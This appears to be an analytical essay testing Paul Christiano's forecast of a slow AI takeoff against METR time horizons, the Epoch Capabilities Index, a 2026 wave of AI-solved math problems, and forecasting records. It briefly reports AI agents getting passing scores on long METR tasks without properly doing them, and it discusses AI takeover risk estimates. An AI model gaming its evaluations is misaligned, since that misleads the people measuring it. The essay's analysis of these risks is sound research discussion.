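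In the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months, while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superintelligence produces inventions that would have taken people centuries, in months or even days. In the slow view, the feedback loop also depends on chip factories, robots and the rest of the physical supply chain. Progress is more gradual, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years, and people can see changes in the physical world before AI takes over all scientific thinking.

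A third group expects no takeoff. In their view, AI might make research modestly faster, or only prevent the slowdown that would otherwise happen as discoveries became harder. Cotra suspected that some of the disagreement came from different uses of the word AGI. People with the shortest timelines often have a less capable system in mind, so they expect a longer wait between that system and superintelligence.

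How much a lead in AI matters depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. If a six-month lead in AI gives a country a lead of centuries in weapons, it could probably impose its will on everyone else. But six months may not matter much if AI only slightly speeds up invention.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) defend a version of the longer view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Like Christiano, they expect continuous change, but they don't assume that it will transform the world within a few years.

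They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously but don't assume it would end in superintelligence. One reason to doubt that it would is the "growing chasm" they describe between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch's experiment and the work of Kirgis and colleagues support this view. METR's estimate doesn't contradict it, since the estimate covers well-specified tasks. Anthropic could double its progress on these tasks without getting much closer to AI that can decide which questions are worth asking.

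The argument about organisations is strongest outside the AI industry, where most firms that use AI have not yet reorganised around it. It is weaker for AI companies, which can start using their systems months before anyone else and have strong reasons to change how they work. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen entirely inside a few companies while hospitals and governments were still adjusting to the models of two years earlier. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent the explosion, and might make it harder for everyone else to notice. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. This would also be useful in such a world, if there were time to do it.

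The length of the rest of the transition would then depend on how much a superintelligent researcher could do without waiting for physical processes. A six-week chemical test still takes six weeks, even if an AI designed it in a second. AI could save time by running many tests at once, or by choosing them so well that it needs fewer. The fast view requires these savings to be enormous in nearly every field, and evidence about how quickly AI improves its own software does little to show whether they would be.

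## How AI progress since 2018 compares with the revised claims

In his 2018 essay, Christiano expected AI performance to improve fairly continuously and predictably. Eight years later, two measures cover enough models over a long enough period to test that expectation. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks.

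### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the first measure works. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

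chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the agent has a 78% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 30% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they can do. The people METR pays to do the tasks start with little background, like new contractors, so an employee who knew the project might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

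The best agents' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). METR's fit for the years after 2023 gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and about 7-fold at the newer one.

METR tried fitting other curves to the data up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the curve of ever-faster doubling that Christiano expects of an intelligence explosion. The faster doubling of recent years could be the start of a hyperbola or a single switch to a steeper exponential, and the data are still too noisy to tell which.

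### One release in months of progress

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

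AI Impacts' method turns this into time ahead of trend. The step from 5 to 12 hours is log₂(12/5), or 1.26 doublings. With a doubling every seven months:

1.26 × 7 − 2.5 ≈ 6 months

The table repeats the calculation for the faster trend, and for both ends of METR's 95% confidence interval.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Ahead of the seven-month trend | Ahead of the 129-day trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end) | −2 months | −2 months |
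| 12 hours (best estimate) | 6 months | 3 months |
| 66 hours (high end) | 24 months | 13 months |

The three-month figure is probably too low, because Opus 4.6 helped to set the faster trend. The range is also wider than the table shows, because the five-hour starting point is uncertain.

The measurement is weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. Reviewers judged that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks, the agent had got a passing score without properly doing the task. METR also first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and then corrected a statistical mistake. If the figure for Opus 4.5 stays the same, the mistake alone equaled about two months of progress on the older trend. METR (2026) explained that March that results depend more on methodological choices as models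 approach the limit of the test.

A larger jump may have gone unmeasured. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. Such a test can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, a difference of 3.3 doublings, or 14 months of progress at the recent rate and 23 at the older one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

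These figures are all far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, but that threshold is almost useless for AI. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, which would take a five-hour horizon to about 720,000 hours, or 360 years of full-time work. It seems more sensible to compare a jump with the length of the takeoff someone expects. A six-month jump is tiny compared with that of the Atlantic telegraph, but it is a quarter of a two-year takeoff.

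The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. So going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved at a constant rate would appear to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down. The step from 5 to 12 hours lies outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so this distortion probably doesn't explain it.

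### Changes of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so the index links benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. It gives each model one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark two, its difficulty D and its steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index uses the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. Its units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer, so it can show that one gap between models is twice as large as another but not that one model is twice as capable as another.

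On this index the clearest events are changes in slope. The pace of the best scores roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did so from late 2025. Bot Mutiny puts the second change in plainer terms, as roughly two years of the old progress in one year. Suppose a company whose progress has accelerated 1.9-fold releases a model every two and a half months. Each release is then only about two months ahead of the old trend:

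2.5 × 1.9 − 2.5 ≈ 2.3 months

After a year, the company is almost eleven months ahead of the old trend, without having made a single large jump. Someone searching for discontinuities could easily miss this lead, though it would matter a great deal to anyone planning around that trend.

One of Christiano's critics had predicted something similar. He thought a really new idea usually changes the rate of progress rather than causing a jump, because its first version is barely better than the old technology. Christiano considered this broadly compatible with his own view. But it weakens the "predictably" in his claim, because nobody can extrapolate a trend past an idea that hasn't arrived yet.

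Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public expected the least progress. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

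Forecasts then changed much more suddenly than the models had. After METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, several prominent people moved their forecast dates forward at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought they should have made much of this change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. Christiano's argument for gradualism assumes that people can see a smooth trend and act on it. The trend was fairly smooth, but many of the people watching it most closely still reacted late.

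### A third of the famous problems in six months

Recent progress in mathematics is harder to reconcile with continuity. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the most in any earlier year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on November 20 with internal Claude models.

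If 32 is more than the total for those 34 years, the earlier total was at most 31, or about 0.91 problems a year. Treating the whole wave as one event gives:

32 / 0.91 − 0.5 ≈ 35 years of progress

Counted as one event, the wave of 32 solutions is a jump of 35 years, which is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. But the solutions came separately, days apart on average, and each was worth about 1.1 years of earlier progress, so none was close to ten years ahead. AI Impacts also starts a new trend after two fast records in a row, so from the third solution onwards its method would compare each new one with the rapid pace of the wave. The wave would then be a couple of one-year jumps followed by a very steep trend.

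A single announcement would have to settle ten of djbinder's hundred problems to count as a ten-year jump. The most likely candidate is OpenAI's release of October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372, fully solving 63% of those and settling special cases of another 27%. The release included 90 of the top 500 problems on a different list. If it had settled the same share of djbinder's hundred, it would have settled 18 problems in a day, or about 20 years of progress.

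The different list is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which language models judged which problem in a pair was more important. ProofAtlas warns that this is not a consensus of experts and that nearby ranks are uncertain. It marks 243 of the 500 entries as open with special cases solved, so the count could change enormously depending on how much credit special cases get. The date of the jump also partly reflects OpenAI's choice to publish hundreds of results on one Tuesday. If it had released each proof when the model found it, the record would look smoother even though the model's abilities would be the same.

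A steady rise in AI ability could produce the whole wave. People have already solved the easier problems, so the ones still open are all above a certain difficulty. In the invented example below, a hundred open problems are spread evenly between difficulty 100 and 120, and AI improves by one point a month.

| Month | AI's ability | Open problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 0 |
| 6 | 94 | 0 |
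| 12 | 100 | 0 |
| 18 | 106 | 30 |
| 24 | 112 | 60 |

The AI solves no famous open problems for a year, and then solves 30 in six months. Someone who had tested it on problems people had already solved would have expected this, unlike someone who only counted the famous open problems it solved.

A few years ago, people made fun of language models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In July 2025 they matched the best high-school students, and about 15 months later they were solving hundreds of research problems. OpenAI's October results took the model about three hours each on average, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. These low costs suggest that many of the problems were already well within the model's abilities.

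However, the example can't rule out a real jump, because an overnight leap in ability from 94 to 106 would also have produced 30 solutions. The order in which the problems were solved could help distinguish the two explanations, since a gradual rise should solve the easier ones first. The Riemann hypothesis was solved late in the wave, which fits a gradual rise. But the October release already contained at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, along with hundreds of lesser ones, and nobody has an independent scale for the difficulty of previously unsolved problems. The threshold explanation seems more likely, mainly because AI had been getting better at easier mathematics for years.

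Even so, mathematics is a difficult case for Christiano's argument, which depends on slightly weaker AI having nearly as large an effect as the stronger AI that follows it. The AI of 2025 was good enough for a gold medal but had settled almost none of the famous problems, and it gave professional mathematicians little useful warning. Tim Santens, for example, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), said he had thought of one of the October results as complete science fiction. If other kinds of work have a similar threshold, AI could improve at them for years with little visible effect and then transform them within months.

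Mathematics may be an extreme case, since a nearly correct proof earns little credit. In most economic work, partial success has value, so weaker systems can be useful much sooner. It would be more worrying if AI research resembled mathematics in this respect.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had few near-term disagreements, but one was over how likely an AI was to be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. In 2021 Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 by solving five of the six problems, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

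Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it should at least double the odds in his favour. Someone who started out 70% confident in Christiano's view and 30% in Yudkowsky's would end up at about 54% and 46%:

(0.7 × 0.08) / (0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.16) ≈ 0.54

This is a noticeable change, but it's only appropriate if the two numbers follow from the two theories of takeoff, and they mostly don't. Neither theory predicts when AI will become good at contest mathematics. The result shows that progress was faster than Christiano had expected, which bears on timelines, but fast progress can still be continuous. Yudkowsky also thought AI probably wouldn't win the medal, unless by "at least" he meant a much higher number.

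Christiano's view fits what happened better. Two companies reached the same standard in the same month, as one would expect in a crowded field with no one far ahead. The larger results of 2026 also came from more than one developer. OpenAI's release came in October, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later.

### What the smoothness proves

Early in 2023, Christiano argued that growing AI revenue was already evidence for a slow takeoff. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so their revenue would have to pass through every smaller amount first. In a fast takeoff, the explosion could come at almost any level of revenue. He supposed that someone who expected a fast takeoff would spread their probability evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. Each tenfold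 increase in revenue without a takeoff would then rule out a sixth of the fast scenarios.

| Yearly revenue reached | Fast scenarios eliminated | Odds for slow takeoff, if even at first |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 to 1 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 to 1 |

He expected revenue of about $1 billion that year and was frustrated that people who predicted a fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, did not acknowledge that this counted against them. He admitted that similar evidence could never favour their side before the end. Similarly, if one person thinks the world will end on the last day of the year and another thinks it will end on a random day, every ordinary day makes the second person less likely to be right.

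Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to cause a fast takeoff, rejected the whole calculation. He said his belief in a fast takeoff didn't imply any prediction about how much money language models would make, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't imply a half-life for tritium. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn more than $1 billion a year, since translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must also believe that weaker AI won't transform the world first, and so must expect its revenue to stop growing at some level.

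Christiano is right that the fast view has implications for revenue in the trillions. But Byrnes's objection is strong at the lower end of the table, where growth that hardly anyone had ruled out still counts as evidence. The odds come from an even spread that Christiano chose for his opponents. If the spread were concentrated above $100 billion, the growth of the early 2020s would provide almost no evidence.

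Others dispute that the smoothness of AI progress so far bears much on the old argument. One participant in a later discussion said that people had expected sudden change once AI could do AI research and improve itself. The smoothness before that point had mildly surprised him, but he didn't know of anyone who had made strong predictions about it. He was willing to bet at two-to-one odds against Christiano's forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year, because AI's capabilities were growing much faster than the economic value it produced.

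Another participant went further, arguing that world output had not begun any unusual doubling, so a takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started and nobody had yet had much chance to see whether it would be slow. Someone answered that takeoff had begun unevenly, with AI that beats most people at programming and mathematics but lacks other abilities. The reply was that this would be worse for Christiano's view. He had said that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where strange things were already happening everywhere, so if takeoff had begun in a world this ordinary, it was a fast one.

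AI's smooth progress up to 2025 is evidence against one part of Yudkowsky's picture. He had thought AI might cross the range of human ability almost at once, but general-purpose AI took years to climb through much of it. The record is much weaker evidence about what happens when AI does most of the research, because that period may only just have started. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. She thinks Anthropic already has. So far in this period, progress has sped up and no developer has obviously leapt ahead, but a period of months is too short to provide much evidence against a takeoff of a year or two.

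Christiano predicted that AI capability would rise continuously and that this would cause economic upheaval. These are separate claims, and the data so far support only the first. Capability has risen smoothly for eight years, while world economic growth has stayed at about 3%.

### Where the three men stand

Hanson told AI Impacts that big, lumpy innovations would count against his view. Reasoning training might qualify, since it appeared around the time that progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed. But if nostalgebraist is right about its history, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI's method within about a year, which is the kind of copying Hanson relied on when he argued that no project would outgrow the rest. Sauer's reaction to the October proofs also fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, because the model succeeded partly by applying a known technique where nobody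 had tried it. However, one general system did this across most of mathematics, and Hanson had expected broad ability to require many specialised tools. His estimate of less than 1% for the probability of a single AI's sudden rise is still untested.

Yudkowsky once expected AI to go quickly from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He later confirmed in an online discussion that he had been wrong about how long this would take, but he did not concede anything about how much room there is above Einstein. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, maintains that AI with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, and still cites the speed with which programs overtook people at Go. Its writers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence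 with anything like current methods.

Language models have progressed more slowly than Go programs did, but the last stretch in mathematics, from the Olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis, took only sixteen months. So although Yudkowsky was wrong about the lower part of the range, this doesn't show that he is wrong about the top of it.

Christiano's position has changed most in its urgency. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI safe, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speaking as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.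 His main concern was that companies were automating AI development, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of research going into the next system.

A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, in an economy growing at 3%, is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 forecast. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, world output would have to grow by about 80% in 2027 alone to complete a four-year doubling that year. Factories could take long enough to build that a four-year doubling still came before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff might technically count as slow. But the point of the prediction was that weaker AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, and that would not have happened. When Christiano raised his estimate of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, he gave less than 10% to outcomes far from the boundary between slow and fast.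 The one-in-three estimate seems to put more weight on such outcomes.

He also said there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He was talking about how society would cope, and research can accelerate without jumps even while society copes badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought Christiano was describing much the same world he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

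He wants companies to go beyond preparation and take the more drastic step of pausing work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, in remarks quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. In 2018 he had relied on close competition to prevent any one project from taking over the world, but by 2026 he feared that this competition would keep all the projects from stopping.
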